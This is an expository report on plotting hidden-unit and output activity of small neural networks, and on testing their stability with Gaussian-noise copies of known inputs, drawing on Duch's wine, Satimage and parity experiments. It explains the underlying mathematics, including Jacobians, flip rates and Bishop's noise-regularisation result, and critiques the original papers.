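# Plotting hidden-unit activity and testing neural networks with noisy copies of known inputs

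## Hidden activity, noise, and what stable, smooth and robust mean

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training tunes until the function gives roughly the right output for a set of examples. One way to inspect a trained network is to feed it examples with known labels, plot the values of its internal units, and repeat this with small random changes added to the examples. If the plotted points hardly move, the network behaves predictably around those examples. If they scatter, or land among the points of another class, the network has a weakness that its test-set score may not show.

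*Coloring black boxes* (Duch, 2018) describes this kind of check for small classifiers, networks that sort inputs into a fixed number of classes. Włodzisław Duch, a computer scientist at Nicolaus Copernicus University in Toruń, first presented the paper at a conference in 2003. Wejchert and Tesauro had already animated small networks during training at IBM in the late 1980s. Their graphics, described in *Neural Network Visualization*, mostly showed the weights, with one window for the state of the output unit.

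### Units, layers and decision boundaries

Each unit in a neural network, except the input units, combines the values it receives from other units into a single number, usually a weighted sum plus a constant. Sarle (2002), in *comp.ai.neural-nets FAQ, Part 2 of 7*, calls this number the net input. The unit then applies a fixed function to the net input, and the result is its activation. A common choice is the logistic or sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−a)), which maps any net input a to a value between 0 and 1. A net input of 0 gives 0.5, 5 gives about 0.993, and −5 gives about 0.007.

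A neural network's units are arranged in layers. The input layer holds the example, such as the chemical measurements of a wine or the pixels of a photograph. The output layer typically has one unit per class. The units in between are called hidden units. The training data contain no target values for them, so training determines what they do. The list of a layer's activations for one input is called an activation vector. A layer of 30 hidden units turns every example into 30 numbers, or a point in a 30-dimensional space. Plotting these points requires projecting them into two or three dimensions, which always loses information.

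The predicted label is usually the class with the largest output. With two classes and a single sigmoid output, the label depends on whether the output is above or below 0.5. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the predicted label changes. With two input values, the boundary is a line or curve on a plot, but with 13 it is a surface that nobody can draw, which is one reason to look at the network's behaviour around particular examples instead.

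Accuracy, the share of examples with a correct predicted label, depends only on which side of the boundary each example falls. Duch objected that all such measures are global. A network's errors may be clustered in a distant part of the input space that is irrelevant to the case at hand, or they may surround that case. He also compared two imaginary networks with ten errors each. One assigns its wrong answers a probability close to 1, while the other assigns them a probability barely higher than that of the right answer. The two have equal accuracy, but a user would have good reason to prefer the second.

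Larger networks have the same problem. Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, trained 2,160 networks to 100% accuracy on the training pictures of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Despite their identical training scores, the networks differed in how well they did on new pictures. A network can also classify an input correctly but misclassify most of the inputs near it. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness*, describe two inputs that both count as correct in an accuracy score, although 99% of the first input's neighbourhood is on the right side of the boundary and only 1% of the second's is.

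### The check in steps

1. Take known inputs from the training set, the test set or both, and run them through the network with its weights frozen.
2. For each input, record the activations of the hidden layer of interest and of the output units.
3. Plot one point per input, with a colour or marker for the correct label. Two units can serve directly as the axes; more than that usually calls for a projection.
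4. Make noisy copies. To every input value add its own random number from a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve) with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the noise level.
5. Run the copies through the same network, plot them on the same axes as before, and compare the two plots.
6. Repeat with smaller and larger σ.

Keeping the axes fixed matters because fitting a new projection to the noisy points may shift everything on the plot for reasons unrelated to the network. It is also useful to calculate the flip rate, the share of noisy copies whose predicted label differs from that of the clean input, because it quantifies part of what the plot shows. The same procedure works inside the network, by adding noise to an activation vector and observing the later layers.

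Using a single σ for all input values in step 4 only makes sense if those values have comparable scales, so measurements in different units need rescaling first. Equal noise in every direction can also produce inputs that never occur. If two measurements always rise and fall together in real examples, independent noise breaks that relationship, and the network's output for such a copy may be of little practical interest. Skurichina, Raudys and Duin (2000) raise this problem for noise in training in *K-Nearest Neighbors Directed Noise Injection in Multilayer Perceptron Training*, and it applies to testing too. To avoid it, they added noise only along the directions from an example to its nearest neighbours in the same class.

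The check also assumes that a noisy copy should keep the original's label. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) state this assumption for photographs in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*. It is reasonable for slight noise but fails at some point as σ grows, and beyond that point a changed prediction may be correct.

### Stable, smooth and robust

A mapping is stable if its outputs for noisy copies stay close to its output for the clean input. It is smooth if its output changes gradually as the input changes. It is robust if it keeps the correct label under every change of a stated kind and size, such as every change that moves the input a distance of at most 0.1.

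A network can easily have some of these properties without the others. One that gives every input the same label is perfectly stable and smooth but useless, and it is robust only at inputs that belong to the class it always predicts. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024) contains an example in which all weights are zero, so the output is zero for every input. In practice, some of Duch's training runs got stuck at a solution that put all examples in the largest class. These networks would score perfectly on a noise test alone, so the check begins with known labels and a plot of the clean inputs.

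A function with a sudden step is not smooth, but it can be stable and robust at an input far from the step. Conversely, an output that slopes gently near the decision boundary is smooth and fairly stable because noise changes it only slightly, but even a slight change may move it across 0.5 and change the label.

Robustness in this sense means that no permitted change alters the label, so random sampling can disprove it but not prove it. Even if a thousand noisy copies all keep the label, a change in some rare direction may still alter it, and a deliberate search for worst-case changes often finds one. Robustness also always refers to particular inputs, because a classifier that uses more than one label has a boundary, and inputs close enough to it will change label. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* notes that only very artificial functions are exceptions.

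*Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a tutorial on classifiers with guaranteed robustness, acknowledges that usage in the literature varies. *Optimization and Abstraction* (2019) defines a network as locally robust in a region if it assigns the same class to every input there. *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property* (2021) discusses a stronger condition, Lipschitz robustness, under which the output may move at most a constant L times as far as the input. This is closer to a numerical limit on smoothness. Han and colleagues use "average-case robustness" for the share of noisy copies that keep the predicted label, which is one minus the flip rate. To interpret a claim that a network is robust, a reader therefore needs to know which changes to the input it covers, how large they are, and whether it holds for all of them or only most. If the permitted change is zero, robustness reduces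 to ordinary accuracy.

### How far small noise moves the output

For small noise there is a simple rule for the size of the output change. Let f be the network, x the clean input and δ the noise. The Jacobian J is the table of slopes at x, in which the entry Jᵢⱼ gives the rate at which output i changes when input value j changes. Close to x the network is nearly linear, so

f(x + δ) − f(x) ≈ Jδ.

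The change in output i is then the sum of Jᵢⱼδⱼ over all input values j. Squaring this sum gives terms of the form JᵢⱼJᵢₖδⱼδₖ. The random numbers δⱼ and δₖ are independent with mean zero, so on average every term with j different from k vanishes. The terms with j equal to k remain, and the average of δⱼ² is σ². Adding up over the outputs gives

expected squared output change ≈ σ² × (sum of all squared entries of J).

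Novak and colleagues derive this rule with a different symbol for the noise variance. If the squared slopes add up to 4 and σ is 0.1, for instance, the expected squared change is 0.04, which corresponds to a typical movement of 0.2. Doubling σ should quadruple the squared change, which gives a quick test of whether the rule still applies at a given σ. If the measured squared change grows by much more or much less than a factor of four, the noise has reached a region where the function bends.

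A small Jacobian is a sign that a network's output is stable, but that output can still be wrong. Novak and colleagues found that networks with smaller Jacobians tended to do better on new pictures, and that the inputs with the largest Jacobians were mostly misclassified. But some misclassified inputs had Jacobians many orders of magnitude smaller than those of correctly classified ones, so noise would barely have changed the network's output for them.

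### How often noise changes the label

The flip rate needs a different calculation, because it depends on the distance to the boundary. Suppose the boundary near x is flat and lies at distance d. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry a copy across. Movement parallel to the boundary is harmless, however many input values there are. For Gaussian noise of equal strength in all directions, the part that matters is itself Gaussian with standard deviation σ. A flip occurs when it exceeds d in the direction of the boundary, so

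flip rate = Φ(−d/σ).

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a random number from the standard Gaussian distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1) falls below t. Its value is 50% at t = 0, about 16% at −1, 2.3% at −2 and 0.13% at −3. An input two noise levels from the boundary therefore flips in about one of every 43 copies. A flat boundary between two classes never gives a flip rate above 50%, however strong the noise.

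Ford and colleagues use the formula in reverse to infer a distance from an error rate. If the network misclassifies 1% of the noisy copies at σ = 0.1, a flat boundary must lie about 0.23 from the original input.

With more than two classes, a noisy copy can cross several boundaries at once, so adding the chances of crossing each one would count that copy more than once. Han and colleagues avoid this with a multidimensional version of Φ that accounts for the angles between the boundaries. For curved boundaries, they replace the network with its linear approximation at x. This estimate becomes less accurate as σ and the curvature increase.

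Counting flips among actual noisy copies avoids these approximations but requires many copies. Han and colleagues needed about 10,000 per input for small image classifiers before the estimate stabilized. With 100 copies, an estimate of a true 16% flip rate has a standard error of nearly 4 percentage points, and a failure that occurs in 1% of copies has a more than one in three chance of being missed entirely. A plot of a hundred noisy points around an example is therefore good for finding gross faults but is weak evidence that the input is safe.

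### Two sigmoid units

The slope, the flip rate and the size of an error can lead to different conclusions, as two small networks show. Each has one input value and one sigmoid output, with a weight of 2 in the first network and 50 in the second. Both have their boundary at the same place, and the clean input lies 0.1 above it, so the net inputs are 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 and 50 × 0.1 = 5. The correct label is the one for outputs above 0.5, and the noise level is 0.1.

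| | Weight 2 | Weight 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Output for the clean input | 0.55 | 0.993 |
| Slope at the clean input | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Flip rate | 16% | 16% |
| Copies with an output below 0.1 | practically none | 7.5% |
| Mean squared output change, by the small-noise rule | 0.0025 | 0.0011 |
| Mean squared output change, actual | 0.0024 | 0.12 |

The flip rates agree because both inputs lie one standard deviation of the noise from the boundary, so the rate is Φ(−1), or about 16%, whatever the weight. But the steep unit is far more likely to be confidently wrong, meaning that its output falls below 0.1. A sigmoid's output does so when its net input drops below −2.2. The steep unit reaches that point only 0.044 beyond the boundary, so noise of −0.144 is enough, and the probability of noise at least that negative is Φ(−1.44), or about 7.5%. The gentle unit reaches it 1.1 beyond the boundary,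 which would take noise of twelve standard deviations.

The slopes at the clean input do not reveal this. A sigmoid output o with weight w has slope w × o × (1 − o). At the clean input, the steep unit's output is so near 1 that its slope is only 0.33, less than the gentle unit's 0.50. At the boundary, the slopes are 12.5 and 0.5. Someone who measured only the slope at the known input would judge the steep unit more stable. The small-noise rule leads to the same mistake. It is accurate to within a few per cent for the gentle unit but too low by a factor of about 100 for the steep one, because copies made with σ = 0.1 reach the steep part of the curve near the boundary.

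But they have to be large enough to reach it. At σ = 0.03 the flip rate is 0.04%, so a plot of a hundred copies would most likely show no flips. This is the main reason to repeat the check at several noise levels.

Duch's account of large weights partly fits the example. He observed that large weights produce almost step-like outputs with sharp boundaries, which he called brittle. In the example, the larger weight makes the wrong outputs extreme but does not raise the flip rate, so its effect can be seen in a plot of output activity but not in a count of flips.

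A linear approximation can still give the right flip rate if it is applied to the values that enter the final squashing function, which are the values Han and colleagues use. In the example, that value is the net input, which is exactly linear, so the approximation gives 16% for both units. If it were applied to the squashed output instead, it would put the steep unit's boundary 1.48 away and predict practically no flips.

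### Noise in training and noise in testing

Engineers added noise to inputs during training long before they used it for inspection. Sarle (2002), in *comp.ai.neural-nets FAQ, Part 3 of 7*, calls the technique jitter and explains that it can help because most functions worth learning give similar outputs for similar inputs, so slightly altering an example and keeping its label is an easy way to make another. Reed and Marks (1999), in *Neural Smithing*, likewise describe jitter as building in an assumption of smoothness.

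Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, worked out what the technique does to the training objective. Regularisation means adding a penalty during training that discourages large weights or steep mappings, and Tikhonov's version penalises squared derivatives. Bishop took the usual squared error, put noisy inputs into it, and expanded the network's output in powers of the noise. After averaging, the ordinary error remains, plus σ² times an extra term with two parts. One is half the sum of the squared slopes. The other multiplies the network's remaining error by the curvature of its output; it can be negative, and would make an awkward penalty. But at the best solution the output for each input is almost exactly the average of the targets for that input, so the remaining error averages out and the second part disappears to the order of the approximation.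 What is left is a penalty of

½σ² × (sum of all squared entries of J), averaged over the data.

This is half the output change in the small-noise rule, and the factor of one half comes from Bishop's definition of the error. Training with small noise therefore has nearly the same effect as directly penalizing the network's expected response to noise.

The result holds only if the noise is small, has mean zero and the same variance for every input value, and is uncorrelated between input values. The data set must also be large, and the network flexible enough to come close to the average target everywhere. Sarle points out that in a linear model with many noisy copies, jitter has the same effect as weight decay (a penalty on squared weights), whatever the size of the noise. In nonlinear models, this is true only if the noise variance is small relative to the curvature. With few copies per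 example, the noise adds randomness of its own, and Skurichina and colleagues report that adding noise then works less well than the corresponding penalty.

The penalty also depends on the error function. For cross-entropy, the usual error for classifiers with sigmoid outputs, Bishop's derivation divides each squared slope by o(1 − o), which is tiny when the output is close to 0 or 1. In the example of the two sigmoid units, ignoring the common factor of ½σ², the squared-error penalty at the clean input is 0.25 for the gentle unit and 0.11 for the steep one. Under cross-entropy the penalties are about 1 and 17, so the steep unit is penalized more heavily even at a point where its output looks flat.

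None of this happens when noise is used as a test, because testing does not change the weights as training with noise does. It only shows what training has produced. The equivalence between noise and regularisation applies only to training, so Duch's noise plots do not themselves make a network more robust, although his mention of regularisation while discussing them could suggest that they do. Sarle warns that too much jitter in training produces garbage and too little has hardly any effect, so one looks for a value in between. Testing has no best noise level. One raises σ until the network's labels begin to change, then asks whether the noisy inputs at that level should still have the same labels as the originals.

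## Output plots for wine and satellite data

Duch tried the check on the output units of small networks that distinguish either three kinds of Italian wine by their chemistry or types of soil in a satellite picture. Each network has one output per class, and he plotted the outputs for each known input as a single point on a polygon, first without noise and then with it. He used Netlab, a Matlab toolbox by Ian Nabney and Christopher Bishop. All his sigmoid networks have a single hidden layer.

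### From outputs to a point on a polygon

For K classes, Duch draws a regular polygon with K corners and gives each class its own corner. An input that switches on only the output for class 1 should land on corner 1, and likewise for the other classes. He adds the condition that an input with every output at 1 should land on the centre. Together these conditions allow only one linear projection:

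position = centre + sum over classes of output × (corner − centre).

Each output moves the point from the centre towards its corner, in proportion to the output's size. For three classes, the polygon is a triangle with sides of length 1, corners at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.87), and its centre at (0.5, 0.29). The paper's text puts the second corner at (0, 1), but its formula gives (1, 0).

For the outputs (0.9, 0.1, 0.2), the horizontal position is 0.5 + 0.9 × (−0.5) + 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.10. The vertical position is 0.289 + 0.9 × (−0.289) + 0.1 × (−0.289) + 0.2 × 0.577, or about 0.12. The point lies near corner 1, as it should. The positions for other outputs are as follows.

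| Outputs | Meaning | Position |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | class 1 only | (0, 0) |
| (0.5, 0, 0) | class 1, weakly | (0.25, 0.14) |
| (1, 0.5, 0.5) | class 1 strongly, the others halfway | (0.25, 0.14) |
| (1, 1, 0) | classes 1 and 2 together | (0.50, −0.29) |
| (0, 0, 0) | no class | (0.50, 0.29) |
| (1, 1, 1) | every class | (0.50, 0.29) |

Adding the same amount to all three outputs does not move the point, because three equal pulls from the centre cancel out. An input therefore appears near the centre whether the network assigns it to no class or to every class. Inputs to a barely trained network also appear there, because its outputs are all near 0.5. Duch describes the central points in his noise plots as inputs with small outputs, but a reader cannot check this from the plot alone. The size of each marker could show the missing information, which is the sum of the three outputs.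 The problem does not arise with two classes, because Duch uses the two outputs directly as the axes of a square. Unrecognised inputs then fall near (0, 0), and inputs in the overlap of both classes fall near (1, 1).

The pentagon he uses for five classes has a further ambiguity. If the outputs for classes 1 and 3 are both 1 and the rest are 0, the point lies 62% of the way from the centre to corner 2, which is between corners 1 and 3. An output of 0.62 for class 2 alone gives the same point. A strange point on a pentagon is a reason to look up the actual outputs, since its position does not determine them.

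### Wine networks with the same number of errors

The wine data cover 178 wines from one region of Italy, with 13 measurements for each, including alcohol content, hue and colour intensity. The three classes are grape varieties, with 59, 71 and 48 wines. According to its description on Hugging Face, the data set is good for a first test of a new classifier but not very challenging. Duch reports that two hidden units are enough to separate the classes perfectly. This makes the data convenient for trying out a diagnostic, because a defect in a plot probably comes from the network or its training rather than from inseparable classes.

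Duch first followed networks with three hidden units during training. After five iterations, the best of 20 networks made 27 errors and the worst made 107. A network that assigns every wine to the largest class makes 178 − 71 = 107 errors, so the worst network had probably learned nothing else by then. After ten iterations, the best network made 5 errors and the worst made 71. Unlike the error count, the plot of the worst network showed that class 3 was well separated, while the points of classes 1 and 2 lay near the centre and below the triangle, where the outputs for both classes are on.

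After 30 iterations, Duch had two networks that made no errors on the training wines. In both plots almost all points sat in the three corners, but one plot also had a few isolated points from classes 1 and 2. Duch reports that the network with the isolated points did significantly worse on test data because it misclassified several new wines close to the isolated ones. He gives no error counts, so the size of the difference is unknown, and he may have noticed the isolated points only after seeing the test results. Still, they were visible in the plot of the training data, even though both networks classified all of those wines correctly.

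A network can also be too small for the problem. Duch obtained one network with a single hidden unit that made 6 errors and another that made 59. In both plots, one class reached its corner while the other two stayed in the middle. A single hidden unit reduces the 13 measurements to one number, and each sigmoid output can only rise or only fall as that number grows. If the three classes occupy successive ranges of that number, the output for the middle class cannot be high in its own range and low in the other two, so at least one class must miss its corner. A network with such a poor plot can still make only 6 errors because the correct output can be the largest of the three even when all three are low.

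At the other extreme, Duch trained a network with 30 hidden units and 513 adjustable weights on two thirds of the wines, about 119. It made no errors on them, but several of the held-out wines landed near the centre of the plot, with all three outputs small. When he added Gaussian noise with σ = 0.02, lines of points appeared between the corners and the centre. If he had rescaled each measurement to a standard deviation of 1, this noise would move a wine by only about 0.07, while two random wines are typically about 5 apart. Some outputs would then have to drop from nearly 1 to nearly 0 within a tiny distance of a known wine.

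The strength of this evidence depends on which wines he copied. According to the paper's text, he added noise to the original data, which would include the held-out wines, but according to the caption, he added it to the training wines. Copies of a held-out wine that already lay near the centre would reveal little that the clean plot did not. If the lines come from training wines, they expose a weakness that the clean training points did not show.

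Duch uses two other networks to illustrate a choice that cannot be made by comparing accuracy. Each made one error on the training data, and they had similar squared errors and identical confusion matrices (tables of which class the network mistakes for which). With 2% noise, one network tended to mix up classes 2 and 3, and the other classes 1 and 2. A user for whom one of these mistakes is more serious would have a reason to prefer one network. The paper has only one plot of noisy copies for each network, so it does not show how much the difference depends on the particular random numbers.

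### Noise under four strengths of regularisation

Duch's most systematic comparison uses networks with three hidden units and penalizes their squared weights, with the strength α set to 0, 0.05, 1 and 5. Netlab's manual page for its standard network, *mlp*, defines α as the inverse variance of a Gaussian prior, an assumption made before training about how large the weights are likely to be. The prior's standard deviation is 1/√α, which is about 4.5 for α = 0.05, 1 for α = 1 and 0.45 for α = 5. A larger α therefore favors smaller weights, which make the outputs change more gradually.

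| α | Training wines | Copies with 5% noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | collapsed into three spots at the corners | some on lines between the corners and the centre |
| 0.05 | very close to the corners, slightly blurred | no longer in the centre |
| 1 and 5 | spread out around the corners | almost all around the correct corners |

The unregularised network has the tidiest plot of clean inputs, but noise disturbs it most. This is the paper's best argument for adding noise, because anyone who judged by the clean plot alone would probably have picked that network.

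Duch says that because some wines of class 1 resemble wines of class 2, and some of class 2 resemble wines of class 3, the predictions at α = 1 and 5 are more realistic. The plots do not establish this. Suppose a network gives its chosen class an output of 0.8 for a group of wines. That is realistic if about 80% of them belong to that class, but if all of them do, the output is too low. With classes as easy to separate as these, the outputs could well be too low. Duch suggests using the plots to choose the amount of regularisation, but one would also want to compare the outputs with the actual class frequencies on new wines. He notes that the network starts to make errors when α is very large.

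### Sigmoid and radial-basis networks

Each hidden unit in a radial-basis network has a centre in the input space, and its activation is highest there and falls off with distance. Duch trained a network with six Gaussian units of this kind, and it made one error on the wine data. Its clean points were more spread out than those of the sigmoid networks, but 2% noise moved them much less. The network still did nothing unexpected at 15% noise. A sigmoid network with six hidden units and α = 0.1 made fewer errors, but it placed many noisy copies close to the wrong corners.

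Duch concludes that the radial-basis solution is more robust and attributes this to its weaker nonlinearities. In this report's terms, the plots show that it is smoother and more stable. They do not show that it keeps the correct label more often, and the sigmoid network's lower error count suggests that it does so less often. The better choice depends on whether the user prefers a few confident mistakes or more mistakes that are visibly doubtful.

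The software's settings may also account for much of the result. Netlab's training routine sets the squared width of every Gaussian to the largest squared distance between any two centres, according to Nabney's manual page, *rbftrain*. A Gaussian that wide still has at least 61% of its peak height at every other centre, so the outputs can hardly change abruptly. If Duch used this routine, the width setting largely determined the smoothness before training. The sigmoid network had only a weak penalty on its weights, and his experiment with α suggests that a stronger penalty would have made its outputs smoother.

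The outputs of the two networks may not be comparable. *rbf*, another page of the manual, gives linear outputs as the default, so they can fall below 0 or rise above 1. Netlab fits them by least squares to targets of 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. UCSD's *Lecture 7*, a set of slides on linear classification, reproduces a textbook passage stating that outputs fitted this way add up to 1 for every input, which would include inputs unlike any in the training set. The outputs of such a radial-basis network can therefore never all be near zero, so its plot would have no lines of unrecognised points running to the centre, however badly the network coped with noise.

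### What the noise percentages mean

The paper describes noise in several ways. For the network with 30 hidden units, Duch multiplied random numbers of unit variance by 0.02, which gives a standard deviation of 0.02. Elsewhere he writes of "5% of Gaussian noise", "3% variance", and noise "with 100% variance". Taken literally, a variance of 3% means a standard deviation of √0.03, or about 0.17, nearly six times 0.03.

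He also does not say what the percentages are relative to. SCI2S's *Wine data set* lists hue from 0.4 to 1.8 and proline, an amino acid, from 278 to 1,680. Without rescaling, σ = 0.02 would be 1.4% of hue's range but about 0.001% of proline's. The original notes to the data, copied on Hugging Face, advise standardising the measurements for classifiers that are sensitive to scale, and Duch probably did so. But 5% of a standard deviation is much less than 5% of the full range, and the percentages in the paper could mean either.

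Plots at the same stated level can still be meaningfully compared, provided the definition stayed the same. It is harder to judge whether a network is stable enough for real use, for which one would want to compare σ with the error of the laboratory's instruments. Duch put the paper's Matlab files and data online, and these would presumably settle the matter.

### Satellite pixels

The second data set, Satimage, is larger and more difficult. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Statlog (Landsat Satellite)* (1993) describes each example as a square of 3 × 3 pixels from a Landsat picture. Each pixel covers about 80 by 80 metres and has a brightness between 0 and 255 in each of four spectral bands, so each example has 36 input values. The label is the type of ground at the central pixel.

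Duch omitted one class to keep his figures legible, leaving five classes and 3,397 training examples. He calls the omitted class mixed soil, but the data has no examples of that class. The counts in John (1994), in *SATELLITE IMAGE DATASET (STATLOG VERSION)*, show that the first five classes add up to 3,397, so he must have dropped very damp grey soil, which has 1,038 examples. This probably made the problem easier, since the two classes his network confused most were the remaining grey soils, grey soil and damp grey soil. John also lists test results for more than 20 methods on all six classes. The best method classified 90.6% of the test examples correctly and an ordinary neural network 86.1%, so the classes do seem to overlap somewhat.

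The network had 30 hidden units and α = 0.05, and it separated most of the points well. Nabney's code shows that Netlab sums the error over all training examples but adds the penalty only once, so the same α has about 19 times less weight per example here than with the 178 wines. This may partly explain why the network had sharp boundaries despite its regularisation.

Duch then selected one example from each class, made 100 noisy copies of it at the 3% level, and plotted all 500. Every copy stayed within its cluster for three of the classes, but the copies scattered for the other two. Many landed in the centre, where Duch says that no output was strong, and others lay on a line between the centre and the corner of a wrong class. Some landed in the middle of a wrong cluster, so a user who saw only their outputs would have no sign that they were misclassified.

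The experiment shows that dangerous regions exist near at least two known examples. It provides much weaker evidence about the three classes that did well. If half of the examples in a class were as unstable as the worst ones, a randomly chosen example would still look stable half of the time. Duch does not explain how he chose his five examples, and a hundred copies of one example can't show how stability varies across its class, as a few copies each of a hundred examples could. The number of copies needed per example is also a question for image classifiers, discussed later.

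Some of the scatter may also come from unrealistic copies. Neighbouring pixels in the same field usually have similar brightness, but adding independent noise to each pixel produces speckled squares that a satellite might rarely record.

### What causes each pattern, and what looks like it

When all the points of a class collapse into one corner, Duch attributes this to large weights, which push the sigmoid outputs almost to 0 or 1. On wine-like data, long training is enough to cause this. Once every training example is on the correct side, doubling the weights of the output units doubles their net inputs and reduces the error further, so without a penalty the weights keep growing. But a class that is far from all the others looks the same on the plot, where outputs of 0.99 and 0.999999 are indistinguishable. Testing with several noise levels can separate the two cases, since a class with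 plenty of room around it stays in its corner at much higher noise levels.

Lines from the corners to the centre arise because each sigmoid output has its own boundary. The region where the output for class 1 is high may end before the region where the output for class 2 is high begins, leaving a strip where no output is high. As a noisy copy moves into the strip, its outputs go from (1, 0, 0) through (0.5, 0, 0) towards (0, 0, 0), and its point moves straight towards the centre. Outputs that go from (1, 0, 0) through (1, 0.5, 0.5) to (1, 1, 1) would trace the same line, but in that case the regions overlap. The sum of the outputs distinguishes the two cases. Points on the line can still be classified correctly. At (0.3, 0, 0), for example, the largest output is still the correct one, so a count of flips would not include this change.

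Points near a wrong corner are the most serious pattern. Duch attributes them to sharp decision boundaries that run close to the data, as in the steep sigmoid unit discussed earlier. Other explanations are less serious. The noise may be strong enough to make a copy of damp grey soil look like grey soil, in which case the new label is reasonable. The original label may also describe its example poorly. John points out that a square of 3 × 3 pixels can straddle a boundary between two kinds of ground, while its label covers only the central pixel. Starting with very small noise helps, because a copy almost identical to its original should keep its label. Looking at the nearest real examples of both classes can also help.

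When all points fall in one cluster, the network is usually giving nearly the same output for every input. One possible cause is a stuck training run, as described earlier, in which case Duch recommends training again. The cluster's position can help identify the cause. At the start of training, when all outputs are near 0.5, the cluster lies at the centre. If the network has learned only how common each class is, its outputs for every wine are 0.33, 0.40 and 0.27, and the cluster lies at about (0.53, 0.23), close to the centre but slightly towards corner 2. An α that is far too large can have much the same effect by shrinking the weights almost to zero.

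Unscaled measurements can produce the same pattern. Netlab's hidden units use the tanh function, which levels off at −1 and 1 once the net input is more than a few units from zero. With 13 inputs, a typical starting weight is about 0.27, so even the lowest proline value among the wines, 278, contributes about 74 to the net input. As a result, each hidden unit starts at practically the same value for every wine. Rescaling the inputs removes the cause, but retraining from new random weights will often fail in the same way. Adding noise does not help in any of these cases because the outputs hardly change.

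### Softmax outputs

Reading the centre as "no class recognised" depends on the outputs being separate sigmoids. Many classifiers instead end in a softmax, which replaces each net input a with e^a and divides it by the sum of these values over all classes, so the outputs always add up to 1. Duch does not name the output function of his wine networks, but it cannot be a softmax, because early in training all three outputs were near 0.5 and so added up to about 1.5.

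Suppose the net inputs of the three output units are −5, −7 and −8. Separate sigmoids turn them into 0.007, 0.001 and 0.0003, which puts the point almost exactly at the centre. The softmax depends only on the differences between the net inputs and turns them into 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, which puts the point at about (0.14, 0.04), close to corner 1. An input that no output unit responds to then looks like a fairly confident member of class 1. In a softmax plot, a point at the centre means that all classes have equal outputs, so the network cannot choose between the known classes. A softmax network can therefore have a much cleaner noise plot than a sigmoid network merely because of its final step.

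Researchers studying how to reject unfamiliar inputs have found the same problem. *Unified Classification and Rejection* (2023) attributes confident mistakes on such inputs to the requirement that the outputs sum to 1. *Collective Decision of One-vs-Rest Networks for Open Set Recognition* (2021) says that a softmax gives an unknown input a high score just because it is closer to one known class than to the others. *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) points out that the reverse can also happen, when an ordinary input near a boundary between several classes gets a low score and is mistaken for an unfamiliar one.

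One remedy is to go back to separate sigmoids. The text classifier in *DOC* (2017) has one sigmoid output per class and rejects a document if every output is below its threshold. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026) describes a plant disease classifier with five such outputs, which can all be low at once. But a sigmoid output can also be close to 1 for an input far from all training examples, so a plot with an empty centre does not prove that the network recognises every input.

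Someone who has only a softmax network cannot get a more informative plot just by swapping the last step. *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy for Open-Set Test-time Adaptation* (2026) reports that accuracy fell significantly, to 89.28%, when a softmax was replaced with sigmoids and nothing else was changed. Restoring it required retraining the final layer. Plotting the net inputs of the output units avoids the retraining, but these have no fixed range and must be rescaled to fit on Duch's polygon.

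### Judging the plots by eye

Duch reports no measure of scatter for any of his noise plots. He describes which points moved and draws his conclusions from that. Looking is enough to spot a gross failure, such as the Satimage copies in a wrong cluster, but judging the difference between α = 1 and α = 5 is more subjective. Overlapping markers make this harder because one point in a corner looks the same as fifty.

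For the same noisy copies, he could have reported the flip rate, the share of copies for which every output is below 0.5, and the share with a wrong output above 0.9. These figures would distinguish uncertain outputs from confident errors, and they could be averaged over many networks and many draws of the noise. The plot would still be useful for finding which wines or pixels were responsible.

Duch also proposed that a classifier should always display a new case among the points of the known examples, so that its user can see whether the case falls inside a cluster, between two clusters or in the centre. This use depends less on fine visual judgement. *Image-based Visualization of Classifier Decision* describes a later technique that fills in the space between the points to draw a dense map of any classifier's decision boundaries.

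However, an output plot cannot show which hidden units cause a defect. Duch (2004) took up that question next in *Visualization of hidden node activity in neural networks*.

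## Hidden-layer plots for the parity problem

Duch's 2004 work has two parts, one on ways to plot hidden-unit activity and one on radial-basis networks applied to the parity problem. The task is to decide whether the number of 1s in a string of bits is odd or even. Anyone can work out the correct label for every possible input, so it is clear which points in a plot of the hidden layer belong to the same class.

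### The corners of a hypercube

Sigmoid and Gaussian units have activations between 0 and 1. The activation vector of two such units is therefore a point in a square, of three units a point in a cube, and of H units a point in a hypercube with 2^H corners. Each corner represents one pattern in which every unit is fully on or fully off.

*Learning to See Analogies* (2020) points out that a plot can use hidden units directly as axes only if there are at most three of them. For larger layers, Duch introduced a projection onto a lattice of hypercube nodes, in which the hypercube's corners become points of a grid. One simple arrangement, which may not be his, plots the activations h₁ to h₄ of four units at horizontal position h₁ + 2h₂ and vertical position h₃ + 2h₄. Each of the 16 corners then has its own point on a 4 × 4 grid. For example, (1, 0, 1, 1) is at (1, 3).

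Different vectors between the corners can still land on the same point, as they can in the polygon projection of the outputs. In this arrangement, (0, 0.5, 1, 1) also lands at (1, 3). The number of grid points also doubles with each added unit, so six units need 64 points and the 30 hidden units of the satellite network would need more than a billion.

### Why parity needs a hidden layer

With two bits, the even inputs are (0, 0) and (1, 1) and the odd ones are (0, 1) and (1, 0). Both pairs average (0.5, 0.5), so any weighted sum of the bits has the same average over both pairs. It therefore can't be higher for every input in one pair than for every input in the other, which means no straight line separates the even inputs from the odd ones.

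Looking at one bit at a time does not help either, since each bit is 1 equally often in both classes. Weijters, van den Bosch and Postma call such a task statistically neutral. In *Learning data structures with inherent complex logic*, Duch (2007) reported that with more than three bits, standard algorithms scored about 50% on strings left out of training, no better than guessing. Changing any single bit reverses the label, so a method that gives similar strings the same label makes errors. The noise check avoids this problem as long as the noise is small, because a copy such as (0.05, 0.97) still clearly represents (0, 1).

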